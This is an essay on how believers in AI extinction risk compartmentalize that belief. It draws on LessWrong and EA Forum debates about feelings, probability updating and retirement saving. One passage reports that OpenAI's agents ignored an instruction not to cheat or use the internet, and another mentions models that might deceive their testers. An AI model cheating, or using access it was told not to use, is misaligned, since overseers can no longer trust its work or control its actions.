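# Compartmentalization as a way of living with the belief that AI may end humanity

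## How beliefs become separated in the mind, and the 2010 dispute over whether that is irrational

Some people think advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction, yet live much as they did before. A researcher who puts the probability at 20 percent might spend his working day testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, then go home, pay into a pension, argue with his wife about kitchen tiles and sleep soundly. Some working researchers do hold such beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10 percent, though he calls the risk from existing models low, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026).

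People disagree about whether the man with the kitchen tiles is being sensible or something is wrong with his thinking. They have argued about this mostly on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers.

Compartmentalization means keeping a belief, goal or feeling from affecting other parts of one's thinking or behaviour to which it is relevant. *Compartmentalization*, an entry in the reference pages of the forum LessWrong, gives the stock example of a religious scientist who does not apply scientific thinking outside the lab. A person who makes tea without thinking about extinction is not compartmentalizing, because a belief about AI has no bearing on how to make tea. Much of the disagreement is about which thoughts and actions the belief is relevant to.

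The doom belief is the belief that there is a substantial probability of AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It usually comes with timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will match or far exceed human abilities. An explicit belief is what a person would state and defend when asked for a considered view, while a gut belief is what the person feels and expects without deliberating. The two may be quite different. The researcher's explicit belief is 20 percent, but his gut belief may be close to zero. Epistemic rationality is forming accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality is choosing actions that achieve one's goals. Acceptance means acknowledging that a bad outcome is possible, without denying it or giving up on preventing it. Someone who has reached acceptance can look exactly like someone who has compartmentalized the belief.

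### Salamon's argument against compartments

In September 2010 Anna Salamon (2010), in *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, asked LessWrong's readers to imagine designing an intelligent mind. Salamon was then on the staff of the Singularity Institute, an early organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but her post is about minds in general and not about AI doom. (She took up people's reactions to AI risk in later posts, in 2020 and 2022.)

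When the mind learns something new, it should revise every belief that the new information bears on, but it holds too many hypotheses and intuitions to check them all each time. It has to guess which ones are relevant, and it will sometimes guess wrong. The difficulty extends beyond human brains. Even checking whether a set of statements in propositional logic can all be true together is an NP-complete problem, which puts it among the hardest of the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Salamon called the resulting gaps accidental compartmentalization, which involves no motive.

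Salamon described a few varieties. Sometimes an abstract belief changes but the specific expectations that depend on it do not. A person who knows that there are no ghosts still expects one in a haunted house, and a person who understands conservation of energy still flinches when a bowling ball swings back towards his face. Goals can be disconnected from motivation in the same way. Someone who wants to lose weight can recite the benefits but does not picture them vividly enough to be motivated by them. People also keep working towards a subgoal after it has stopped serving the larger goal, which she called a failure to flush garbage.

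The designer also has to give the mind an internal indicator of success, which will strengthen any habit that raises it, including habits that do not help achieve the goal. LessWrong's users call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated the reward centres of their own brains through wires. A creature rewarded by a sense of status, for example, can raise that sense by keeping company with people who agree with it. Salamon called this second source of separation reinforced compartmentalization. It is harder to deal with than the accidental kind because the mind has been trained into it.

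The simplest form of wireheading is a distorted reward signal. If it feels good to believe that one's methods work, that feeling reinforces the lines of thought that reach this conclusion, and the choices of reading and company that lead to it. Salamon noted that this goes beyond conscious wishful thinking, because the reward also affects which questions a person asks. Her next form is the ugh field, a subject a person avoids because thinking about it hurts. For example, the longer a bill goes unpaid, the worse it feels to think about, and the avoidance can spread until the person stops acting in a whole area of life. In the last form, wireheading takes up people's time, as when they spend hours rehearsing why they are right or going through the motions of studying and feeling diligent.

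Ugh fields can persist in a mind that learns from reward, even though paying the bill feels better in the end than dreading it. Salamon guessed that this is because the simple processes behind most learning improve things only by small steps. The next small step from "avoid thinking about the bill" is to think about it a little, which hurts, so these processes keep the avoidance in place even when the person can foresee the relief of paying.

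She offered four remedies. The first was to find an external goal you care about deeply and keep it in view, so that real progress attracts you more than the feeling of progress. The second was to put evidence and goals into plain, concrete words, because "Aunt Jane is dead" reaches more of the brain than "Aunt Jane passed away". The third was to make the painful thought less painful, for instance by working out in advance how you would live if it were true, or by breaking a frightening task into small next actions. The fourth was to learn the common patterns, such as refusing to write off money already spent, until correcting them is a habit. The post's ambitious claim was that all four would help epistemic and instrumental rationality together. She supported it with an argument from design and many recognizable examples. She cited no measurement showing that people who break down their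 compartments do better, and she presented the larger promise, "a rationality for the whole mind", as a suspicion.

Salamon did not apply the scheme to the doom belief, but it is easy to apply to the researcher with the pension. Some of his compartmentalization may be accidental. Perhaps he fills in the pension form using a picture of 2055 that he formed before he thought about AI and has had no prompt to revise. Perhaps "reduce the risk from AI" is a goal he can state but not picture, so he spends his mornings on email, or perhaps he is still polishing a test that newer models have made useless. The reinforced varieties are less innocent. He enjoys his job and likes to think of himself as useful, and he has concluded that the job he already has is the best thing he can do about extinction. Salamon's list of suspicious conclusions includes almost the same one. He may have an ugh field around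 timelines, so he skips new forecasts and puts off discussing with his wife whether to have children. Or he may spend his evenings arguing about extinction online, which lets him feel he is taking it seriously without changing anything.

Rewards can also push him towards alarm. If his friends respect gloomy forecasts, the same mechanism will protect an estimate of the risk that is too high. Or he may have no compartment at all, and may have thought about the pension and decided that an 80 percent chance of reaching old age is a good reason to save. His behaviour would look the same in each case.

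### Compartments as a safety device

A month before Salamon's post, Will Newsome's *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010) made a more sweeping case on the same forum. Newsome pictured beliefs as nodes in a web, and defined taking an idea seriously as updating one node and then carrying the change accurately and completely through all the others. His model was the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who on first reading about the Singularity (roughly, the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people) treated it as an idea that had to affect every other belief, rather than thinking "neat" and going back to other things. Newsome's list of ideas that deserved this treatment began with existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or future.

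A commenter called rwallace replied that human thought has compartments for the same reason that warships do, to limit the spread of damage. He gave the example of *Darwin's Black Box*, a book against evolution by a professional biochemist. Rwallace thought the biochemist had researched the book carefully but still made arguments that a layman could refute in five minutes, because he had let his faith influence his biochemistry. Keeping the two apart, as most religious scientists do, would have saved him from a gross professional error. Rwallace added that everyone of any intellect holds at least one bad idea that would do harm if acted on, so we should be slow to remove the bulkheads. Salamon later quoted the warship line but left out its original target, the Singularity. Under Newsome's post, rwallace had said that this was the idea that most needed a bulkhead, because he considered it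 mistaken and "immensely harmful if not compartmentalized". So one of the earliest defences of compartmentalization on LessWrong was already an argument for containing something close to the doom belief.

Other commenters criticized the comparison to a ship's bulkheads. They argued that bulkheads are not worth having if leaks are common and nobody repairs them because only one compartment floods, and that a warship whose gunners cannot coordinate their fire will lose the battle even if it stays afloat. One person said that compartments protect you from your successes as well as your failures. On another reading, the biochemist's problem was that his faith influenced his science but not the other way around.

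These are fair objections, but they don't address rwallace's main premise. People do hold large mistaken ideas, and a mistaken idea feels no different from a correct one to the person who has it. The value of compartmentalization then depends on how often one's dramatic conclusions turn out to be wrong, and most people overrate their own reliability here. A commenter concluded that nobody should take ideas seriously without also taking uncertainty seriously, and that ignoring ideas is a crude correction for overconfidence, but better than none. One participant wrote that following very big and frightening ideas all the way through had driven several LessWrong members "nuts", but declined to name them. That is an anecdote, and the participant still thought compartmentalization was bad in most cases.

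Salamon conceded the danger on the day her post went up. She wrote that someone who believes in heaven and hell but seldom thinks about it will act fairly normally, while someone who works out the expected consequences might let fear of hell govern everything. The belief that AI may end humanity is similar, because it also concerns a loss so large that even a modest probability can outweigh everything else once a person calculates the expected consequences.

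Salamon argued that the harm comes from letting a new claim overwrite old knowledge. A convert goes wrong by letting scripture replace what he knows about how to reason in biology, and an enthusiast for evolutionary psychology by letting a simplified theory replace what he has learned from actual dates. She therefore advised people to preserve what experience has taught them and to remember the details of the evidence, not just the conclusion. She also advised them to keep contrary intuitions in view, even those whose source they cannot identify, and not to decide in advance that the explicit belief is right and the gut belief wrong. Finally, she suggested that they ask what most people would do in their place, or what they themselves would do if they compartmentalized more, and do that if it looks like the better bet.

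A user called orthonormal described such a case. After losing a belief in God, orthonormal decided to keep the old ethics until there was a really good reason to change some part of it. A nihilist period followed anyway, but it did less damage than it might have. The ethical beliefs that had truly depended on the theology did eventually change.

The rules are sensible, but they concede a lot to compartmentalization. A person who follows them acknowledges the frightening belief without letting it decide what he does, and the last rule allows him to behave, for now, exactly as if he were still compartmentalizing. The advantage over plain compartmentalization is that he can still examine the belief. The rules also do not tell him when old knowledge is out of date, which is the hard part of judging a claim that the future will be unlike the past.

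Salamon returned to the problem in October, in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010). She wrote that people avoid some subjects both because the conclusion might hurt and because they fear reaching a false one. She thought the second fear could be trained away, because reasoning is like a friend who is often wrong, and once you know his limitations you can listen to him without coming to harm. One commenter, who had worried that the Singularity Institute's focus on an intelligence explosion might itself be a product of faulty reasoning, was partly reassured. Another, who had joined a multi-level marketing company through a series of steps that all seemed logical at the time and lost a year and most of their friends, warned that being able to list your biases does not make you immune to them.

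### The golfer

The longest exchange in the comments on Salamon's post was about a different objection, that an accurate belief can make someone perform worse. A commenter called pjeby argued that a golfer who pictures every shot as a hole-in-one plays better than one who expects an average shot, even though most shots will miss, as long as the knowledge that the picture is false doesn't intrude. pjeby considered this a useful form of compartmentalization. As support, pjeby cited findings by two psychologists, Richard Wiseman's that people who expect luck get more of it and Martin Seligman's that optimists outperform realists wherever skill depends on staying motivated.

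Salamon first worried that the walls needed to protect a false belief might weaken a person's ability to "think, care, and act" with the whole mind. She then questioned whether the golfer believes anything false. She distinguished wholeheartedly aiming at the hole from predicting that the ball will go in, since a golfer who predicted it would bet money on the shot and be shocked to miss. Richard Kennaway, who had shot for a county pistol team, agreed, saying that when he aimed at a target he did not think at all about whether he would hit it. When pjeby replied that they were now arguing about definitions, Kennaway pointed out that pjeby had already excluded betting, which LessWrong treats as the standard test of belief.

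Newsome took a middle position. He saw little harm in a useful falsehood for golfers, or for people who just want to hand in their papers on time, but he wrote that it becomes a problem for a neurosurgeon or an "FAI programmer", meaning someone who builds AI that is supposed to be safe. He suggested being an optimist while performing and a realist the rest of the time. In pjeby's view that would not work, because optimism helps largely by making people willing to practise, and practice takes up most of the week.

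Late in the thread, JenniferRM pointed out that the two sides had different mental processes in mind. One was control of attention, such as shutting out distractions in the minutes before a shot, and the other was prediction, such as working out three days ahead how to bet on your own game. A person can be good at both, and neither requires a false belief.

That seems right, and it greatly weakens the golfer example as a defence of living with a false estimate. The research that pjeby cited is also about what people expect of themselves. It may support a researcher who is a little too hopeful that his own project will work, but not one who lowers his estimate of the danger to feel better. Newsome's distinction between occupations can also apply within one person's working day. While the researcher is hunting for a bug, he is in the golfer's position, and thoughts of extinction would only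 distract him. An hour later, when he has to judge whether a model is safe to release, he is in the surgeon's position.

### What became of the companion arguments

Newsome disowned *Taking Ideas Seriously*. A line at the top now reads "I, the author, no longer endorse this post", and in March 2012 he included it in a list titled *Posts I repent of*. Even the original was less absolute than its reputation suggests, since Newsome warned in it that taking certain ideas seriously is not always best for one's mental health, and that ignorance can sometimes be the instrumentally rational state of mind.

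The best-known argument on the other side is older than either post. Phil Goetz's *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009) observed that converts are often more zealous than people born into a religion. People who grow up with a faith learn which of its commands everyone quietly ignores, while converts read the book and try to do what it says. Goetz argued that every culture carries dangerous ideas, along with blind spots that stop people from acting on them. These blind spots are not logical, so a little reasoning can remove them and leave the dangerous ideas in place. He cited a study in which more than half of 75 Muslim terrorists had attended a Western college, and suspected that they had learned there to follow beliefs to their conclusions.

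The evidence is thin. As a commenter noted, converts choose their religion, so they are likely to be zealous already. The college figure has other possible explanations, such as that people who study abroad find it easier to carry out attacks abroad. Goetz's mechanism is plausible even without this evidence, and another commenter thought the Singularity Institute was an example of it. Most people say that the world is worth saving and that all lives count equally, and the institute's "nerds" had acted on this and struck everyone else as weird, which the commenter thought was to their credit. The mechanism can't show whether the commenter was right, because it works the same way on true ideas as on false ones.

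Goetz also did not conclude that people should keep their compartments. He suggested being cautious when you depart from everyone around you, though he added that most people are already too cautious about this, and taking a second look at any conclusion that repels you. Mostly he wanted people to know that it could happen to them. Unlike Newsome's post, his has lasted, and a passage from it now serves as the entry on the subject in the AI Alignment Forum's *Memetic Immune System*.

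When effective altruists discussed the question on their forum in January 2015, one of them said that LessWrong had first opposed compartments and later changed its mind. The dates do not really support that, since Goetz wrote a year before Salamon, and Salamon qualified her argument within hours. But the same person's advice, to break down compartments only with safety measures in place, fairly summarizes where the argument had got to. Effective altruists could hardly have gone further in defending compartments, because their movement owes a great deal to an argument that works only on people who connect their beliefs. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them should also give money to save a child far away.

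Salamon's later idea of mental "buckets", which she wrote about in December 2016, makes the choice less stark. In a bucket, two separate questions share a single answer, so a person cannot say yes to one without saying yes to the other. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017), a short post by another LessWrong user, connected this idea to Goetz's. Reasoning sometimes ties together questions that ought to be separate, but a person who knows how to separate them again has less to fear from it. If the researcher has "AI may well kill everyone" and "nothing I enjoy matters any more" in one bucket, he can keep enjoying his evenings only by refusing to think about the first. Separating the two would let him think about the risk as often as he needs to and still enjoy his evenings.

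## Keeping a belief in AI doom out of one's feelings

A person can reason about extinction without much emotion, as an actuary reasons about house fires. Michelle Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *feelings about the end of the world* that effective altruists mostly do this, discussing probabilities and threat models more than their emotions. A researcher who puts the risk at 20 percent might choose his projects by that number and feel nothing in particular about it, and it isn't obvious that anything would be wrong with that.

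### What the belief did to people who took it in

In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) drew on twelve years of conversations with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take the arrival of superhuman AI seriously. She worked at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, and some participants went on to work on AI safety. She had watched many of these people struggle with ordinary life. Someone who used to buy hot cocoa without a thought now wondered whether to agonize over every cup. Another went to the beach because good effective altruists avoid burnout, but the friends there seemed to be making "meaningless mouth-noises". People gave up learning mathematics or history for fun, lost interest in their colleagues and partners, or began to doubt that honesty mattered when the stakes were so high.

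Salamon guessed that this is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion, but works similarly. Nearly all believers and atheists agree that it is worth getting out of bed and fine to care about one's friends. But a believer may have learned both as consequences of what God wants, so someone who stops believing may doubt them until they find other grounds. Honesty also has several justifications, and Salamon thought that many of them apply more strongly when the stakes are high. Someone who learned only the everyday justification has to work out the rest.

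Zvi Mowshowitz, a commenter, thought she had the comparison backwards. He found it odd for someone who stops believing in God to feel unable to buy cocoa, but understandable for someone who has just started believing, because an enormous new purpose makes everything else look like waste. Ben Pace replied that losing faith in civilization's ability to look after itself does feel like losing a religion, since the power that "made things okay" has gone. Both descriptions could be accurate for different people. But if Mowshowitz is right about most of them, their main problem is a sense of duty rather than fear, and they would suffer from it even if the thought of extinction left them calm.

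Kaj Sotala's reply supports this. Sotala had been through most of the disruptions on the list and traced them to existing guilt and feelings of worthlessness, because the same thing had happened without AI. When a depressed and suicidal friend clung to Sotala for help, Sotala similarly questioned having any right to rest while the friend was so much worse off. Rejecting the more extreme forms of utilitarian thinking helped, but the problems cleared up more thoroughly only after Sotala dealt with the underlying feelings. Sotala also suspected that people with this weakness are especially drawn to rationalist ideas, because a system of correct reasoning seems to offer them a way to redeem themselves. If so, Salamon's few hundred people probably make the belief look more damaging than it would be to most people.

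The disruption was also temporary for some people. As a student, Pace began meetings with friends by listing ten or fifteen possible topics and working out which were most useful. He marked his 20th birthday with a half-hour slide presentation on his life plan. He later called these transitional problems, and said the whole process had made him happier and given him stronger friendships.

Salamon named two further causes: the shock of contemplating one's own and everyone else's death, and the loss of people's defences against strange ideas, partly through the efforts of rationalists. In 2010 she had mostly treated compartments as faults to repair. She later listed compartmentalization among the habits that LessWrong's founding essays try to disable, and said that the costs of doing so are easy to underestimate.

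Salamon accepted that keeping the subject abstract helps some people, but she gave two reasons why it is not enough. First, it often fails, because the subject affects people more than they intend or realize. Many people who told her that AI risk was "only abstract" to them burst into tears or showed some other strong emotion when asked certain questions. Second, she thought that the best research needs a vivid picture of the problem. Mathematicians try to understand why a theorem is true as well as checking the proof, and the physicist Richard Feynman wanted students to think of water when they used the phrase "materials with an index of refraction".

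The tears are good evidence that some people misjudge their own detachment, but not that everyone does. The point about research is narrower than it looks, because a researcher studying how a model might deceive its testers has to picture the model and the testers, but not his wife's funeral.

### How much more worried a coherent person can expect to become

Another argument against detachment comes from probability theory. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk, noticed that each impressive new AI model made many people much more worried about extinction, including people who had expected the models to improve. He had reacted the same way. He thought that anyone who expects to be more frightened by a stronger AI should usually be more worried already.

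The reasoning starts from a rule about consistency. A coherent believer's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, each weighted by how likely they are to end up holding it. If the average were higher, they would already have grounds for a higher number. It follows that someone at probability p has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times p. Call the chance of getting there q. Those futures contribute at least q × kp to the average, and the remaining futures cannot contribute less than zero. So q × kp can't exceed p, and q can't exceed 1/k. (The average has to come out right whenever the person stops to check, including the moment they first reach kp, so the limit covers touching that level and not just finishing there.)

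Suppose someone puts the risk at 1 percent. Of 1,000 futures they consider equally likely, AI kills everyone in ten. If they expected their estimate to reach 2 percent in 600 of these futures, about 12 of those 600 would have to end in catastrophe, which is more than the ten in total. They can therefore expect to reach 2 percent in at most 500 futures, a 50 percent chance, and 10 percent in at most 100, a 10 percent chance. Even then, they would have to expect their estimate to fall to zero in all the other futures.

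Carlsmith had broken this rule. In 2021 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65 percent. Together these implied that if such machines did arrive, he would be about 92 percent confident of survival. On reflection he expected to be much more scared than that. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards, a change that, given his earlier estimate, he should have thought less likely than not.

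Expecting to become more worried isn't always a mistake. Carlsmith borrowed an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and 80 percent sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8 percent. A mile on, you will pass a sign if the river is safe. Most likely there will be no sign, and your risk will rise to 10 percent. You can expect this rise and still be consistent, because in the other 20 percent of cases the risk drops to nothing. Somebody who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably survivable is in a similar position, and can consistently expect to get a little more worried as it approaches, but not to jump to 50 percent.

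The rule applies to pessimists too. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure of doom should think there is at most a 1 percent chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99 percent. The rule does not show which estimate is right, and Carlsmith warned that it is better to say "oops" than to stick to a bad number for the sake of consistency.

### From a probability to a feeling

Estimating the chance of AI doom at 20 percent doesn't settle how frightened a person should be. According to LessWrong's summaries of Yudkowsky's book *Rationality*, strong emotions can be rational, as when someone is happy because they rightly believe that something good has happened. Fear of AI can therefore be rational too, but this principle doesn't determine how much fear is appropriate.

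Carlsmith came to see his lack of fear as a possible sign that he wasn't using information he had. For years he had been convinced by the arguments for AI doom without being afraid. Late one night at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, he asked someone passing through the kitchen how to imagine AI killing everyone, but the answer, "whirling knives", did not help. At first he took his calm as some evidence that the arguments were wrong. Later he noticed that things he had fully expected still surprised him. For example, he had agreed with a friend that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations. Months afterwards he saw a paper in which 25 artificial agents shared a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, though he had learned almost nothing new. In Salamon's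 terms from 2010, this is accidental compartmentalization.

Future feelings can also be a poor guide. Carlsmith gave the example of a nervous flyer, who will think a crash more likely once the plane is in the air but should not raise the estimate in advance. He still tended to trust his future self about AI, because his future self will have seen more. He said this trust must also apply if he encounters advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected.

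His other examples are harder to fit to the arithmetic. A recruit may know that some of his friends will die, and even guess correctly how many, and still be horrified when it happens. A patient with a terminal diagnosis always knew that they would die. In these cases people feel far more than before without having been wrong about the probability. Carlsmith called what they gain "realization" and distinguished it from belief, saying he would trust a journalist about the number of casualties but a soldier about what a casualty is.

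So only some kinds of detachment violate the rule about averages. If the researcher knows that a frightening demonstration would move him from 20 percent to 50, and he fully expects to see one, then 20 percent is too low. If he expects to be terrified and still say 20 percent, he has nothing to correct. He might want the realization for other reasons, such as to be sure he is giving the problem enough weight, but probability theory doesn't require it. He even has some reason to keep his feelings from affecting his estimate. Carlsmith admitted that his own estimate varied from day to day. On some days he couldn't see how things would go well, and on others the argument for doom seemed oddly specific.

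### When the feelings catch up

Carlsmith included a short caution that making doom vivid is not always good for people. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* (2023) is an anonymous first-person account of an earlier case. About six months before writing it, the writer had realized on a gut level that they were going to die. In the same period, their gut belief about AI caught up with their explicit belief. They became depressed, put off their exams and ran their university's effective altruism group badly. They lost much of their motivation to work, and their remaining altruism had to compete with a new concern for self-preservation. They also thought less clearly and were much worse at judging which causes deserved priority.

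In return, they examined their beliefs about AI more closely and engaged with some philosophy. They thought their opinions on AI safety had improved a little, but not enough to be worth it.

The author gave several reasons why others might fare better. The author had always been good at acting on beliefs without feeling them, so had little to gain from feeling this one. They had a history of obsessive-compulsive disorder in the form of rumination, and other difficulties at the time had probably left them more open to depression. They also faced two frightening facts at once, and the ordinary one, that everybody dies, may have caused much of the harm. This is a single case with no comparison, but it shows that someone can act on the doom belief without feeling it, and that feeling it can make them act on it less.

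Carlsmith replied that he was sorry, and that how to handle one's feelings in practice and what they reveal about the truth are separate questions that both matter. The distinction is sound, but here the answers affect each other. The author concluded that, on balance, feeling the beliefs had made them worse at forming true ones. Depression can make a person less accurate as well as less happy if it stops them from thinking clearly. The author said that nobody should change their estimate for the sake of their health, and advised only that some people not try to feel what they already believe.

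A LessWrong user described a more precarious calm in 2026. After a brief period of dread on first encountering the arguments about AI, the user had settled down, mostly by relying on reasons why language models would never scale up to superhuman intelligence. The user called these reasons coping mechanisms that they were barely conscious of. Within a few weeks the reasons stopped feeling convincing, and the user began to have nightmares, ruminate, and fear that it would all get worse as AI improved.

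Both writers had kept their fear down, but the student's calm did not depend on any claim about AI, while the LessWrong user's depended on believing that language models would stall. Each new model therefore threatened the user's calm. Wanting to stay calm also gave the user a motive to keep that belief, which is how Salamon's reinforced compartments form. That doesn't make the user's reasons foolish. People often call an argument a coping mechanism only after it has failed them, and one commenter sensibly suggested looking for weak points in the case for death within five years. But a person who wants to stay calm would do better not to depend on a forecast.

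Losing the calm can bring some relief. In the same year, someone at an AI safety organization who had never quite believed in the worst scenarios learned that OpenAI's agents had ignored an instruction not to cheat or use the internet. The person was scared, but also felt clearer, and was relieved to no longer have to reconcile a good argument for those scenarios with a deep sense that they couldn't happen.

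### Yudkowsky's decision to stay sane

Journalists sometimes ask Eliezer Yudkowsky how he copes with the end of the world, which he considers the likely result of the present course. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, published in December 2025, describes his three methods, which he predicted would help almost nobody. One is to refuse the role of the man driven mad by approaching doom, which Yudkowsky, a fiction writer, regards as a cliché. Another is to refuse to make the end of the world a story about himself. He sided with President Truman, who lost patience with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for talking about his guilt over the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky had spent his own teenage years trying to speed up self-improving AI. He said that he had reviewed the mistake and changed his policies, but saw no point in making his remorse the focus.

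The last method was simply to decide to stay sane. He compared it to a trick he sometimes uses to get out of bed, in which he pictures himself getting up and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. Similarly, he does not give himself a script in which the approach of doom makes him do something stupid. He thought that people who keep telling themselves a breakdown would be natural are more likely to have one.

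Yudkowsky took care to distinguish this from self-deception, since the two are easily confused. He keeps what he calls a firewall between whether something is true and whether believing it would be useful. When a commenter proposed expecting to stay sane because that was the most constructive attitude, he rejected the idea as "exactly as insane". "Beliefs are for being true," he wrote. "Use them for nothing else." Salamon used the example of the golfer to draw the same distinction between aiming and predicting.

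Sotala asked what sanity would mean in this situation. People may not know how to respond sensibly to the end of the world because it is so unlike anything they have prepared for, particularly if they find meaning in leaving something behind. One reply suggested staying still and dying quietly, which is at least better than going crazy, and switching to a better plan if you think of one. Another commenter objected that avoiding melodrama is a low standard, because people can also lose touch with reality quietly, by pushing unwelcome information away with avoidance and contempt. The commenter saw a hint of this in how Yudkowsky wrote about journalists. Another participant had learned as a child to reason through tantrums by shutting off emotion, and linked this to later trouble recognizing feelings at all.

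These dangers are real, but Yudkowsky was mostly not describing compartmentalization. He believes that doom is likely, says so in public and has built his working life around it. He blocks the step from "the world is ending" to "therefore I will fall apart", and the second doesn't follow from the first. He also didn't claim to have got rid of the feelings. He said he had no simple way to switch off suffering, doubted that searching for one would end well, and would have answered differently if asked how to avoid feeling awful. His method closest to compartmentalization is refusing to dwell on his emotional reactions. If a reaction showed that he was exhausted or had misjudged somebody, ignoring it would keep that information out of decisions it bears on.

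He also admitted that his methods have a limited reach. One AI researcher in the comments didn't know why he was sleeping badly until his girlfriend pointed out that he was reading *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, in bed. He had no dramatic script to give up, and he slept fine once he stopped reading the book. Another commenter was pleased but hoped the moral was not simply to avoid stressful subjects. He asked whether the researcher had gone on to read the book during the day, and the researcher had not.

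## Keeping a belief in AI doom out of everyday decisions

Sceptics often ask believers in AI doom whether they are saving for retirement. The psychologist Paul Bloom asked this of a computer science professor who had just told a festival audience that AI had a 99 percent chance of wiping out humanity in about ten years. The professor dodged the question, and Bloom suspected that the belief didn't affect how the professor lived. According to *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post about the exchange, the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen often challenge worried people to bet on their predictions, and dismiss their ideas when they won't.

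The post's author saw some merit in this but gave several reasons why a sincere believer might behave normally. Someone who bets on collapse by 2030 loses the bet if it comes in 2032, and winnings from a bet on extinction are worthless. Odd financial behaviour also makes others trust a person less, which is a problem for anyone trying to persuade a funder or a policymaker. The author added that people who learn they are dying mostly go on spending and saving as before, apart from medical costs. They may be in denial, but their behaviour is little evidence that they doubt the diagnosis.

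Saving for a pension is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in AI doom, though it could still be a sign of compartmentalization. An EA Forum user who works on detecting dangerous pathogens expected AI to bring serious changes within two to five years, and planned for them at work. At home, the same person chose solar panels by looking at historical returns, saved for retirement and booked dance gigs a year ahead, and admitted to having basically ignored AI in these decisions. On reflection, most of them still seemed right, because how well the family invested will hardly matter if AI leaves everyone either rich or dead. Their private choices matter most if AI turns out to be no bigger than the internet. The solar panels did look like a possible mistake, because they tied up money. The pension contributions stayed the same, but the user had now taken the belief about AI into account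 when deciding to make them.

Asking whether the choice would change if the probability or the timeline changed a great deal may help to tell the two situations apart. This test is a new suggestion and does not come from the forums. Suppose the researcher who puts the risk at 20 percent became convinced that it was 90 percent, and within five years. If he would then cut his pension contributions, he is probably taking the belief into account already, and 20 percent is too low to change his decision. If he would keep paying the same amount and can't say why, he has probably never taken the belief into account. His reason matters because some choices, such as visiting his mother in hospital, are right at any probability.

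People are bad at predicting what they would do, so it is better to look at what they have done where possible. If someone's estimate of the risk rose from 2 to 20 percent over five years and they never reconsidered a long-term plan, that is better evidence than their answer to a hypothetical question.

### What retirement savings are worth

On average, savings lose value in proportion to the chance that their owner will never use them. A 10 percent chance leaves them worth 90 percent of their usual value, a 50 percent chance leaves half, and a 90 percent chance leaves a tenth. Someone who puts the chance at 90 percent therefore seems to have little reason to save.

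A person who expects AI doom still has reason to save for retirement, because doom may not come. The first pounds he saves would pay for food and heating when he is seventy, while the last pounds of a large pension would pay for cruises. Suppose, for illustration, that in old age one of the first pounds would be worth as much to him as £20 of spending today, and one of the last as much as £1.50. He should save a pound whenever its value, averaged over the chances of doom and survival, is more than the £1 of spending he gives up today.

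| Chance of never using the money | Average value of a pound for food and heating | Average value of a pound for cruises |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £18 | £1.35 |
| 50% | £10 | £0.75 |
| 90% | £2 | £0.15 |

If he puts the chance of doom at 10 percent, he should save for both the cruises and basics like food and heating. At 50 percent he should give up the cruises, but he should keep saving for food and heating unless the chance is above 95 percent. The researcher, at 20 percent, should save exactly as he did before he heard of AI risk. The professor, at 99 percent, should save nothing, so Bloom's question was fair to ask him. Asking it of most people who hold the doom belief reveals much less.

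A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that if there were a 95 percent chance of the universe disappearing overnight, you should plan for the other 5 percent. This is easy to accept because nobody could enjoy much extra spending before morning, but over ten years, people who save give up more enjoyment. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a draft on the EA Forum, offers a rule of thumb that allows for this: you estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire, and save that percentage of what you would normally save. Initial calculations in the draft suggested saving somewhat more than that, to be equally sure of not running out of money.

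In this sum, p is the probability that money becomes useless, which can happen in a very good future as well as through doom. Fortune reported that Elon Musk said in 2026 that saving for retirement was pointless because AI and robots would end scarcity, so an optimist's p can be higher than a pessimist's. The sum omits the possibility that savings might become far more valuable. A commenter on a 2026 LessWrong post imagined $1,000 growing to $1 million by 2040, though the post's author thought such returns unlikely.

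Retirement savings can also be available before old age. Jeff Kaufman (2024), in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, pointed out that Americans can withdraw from some retirement accounts early in several ways, and that the accounts offer tax advantages and protection in bankruptcy. Someone who expects the end in fifteen years may therefore do better with such an account than with ordinary savings. Saving can also benefit people now. *Rational retirement plans* gives "a sense of normalcy" as its author's main reason for saving, despite uncertainty about which futures would make savings matter.

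### What an emergency justifies

By 2022 various people had told Salamon that they had put parts of their lives on hold because AI risk was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) she asked when that makes sense. Her first principle was that the answer depends on the time-scale. People can get more done now by skipping sleep and exercise, running up credit card debt or calling in favours, but this leaves them worse off later. Losing a night's sleep may be worthwhile if you have five hours to solve a problem, but not if you have a year.

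Her second principle was that whether to sacrifice your general abilities for a goal depends on how well you know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows what the extra money will achieve, and might sensibly take a job that leaves them too tired to think. People without such knowledge do better to protect their general abilities, which come partly from reading widely, trying new skills and making friends.

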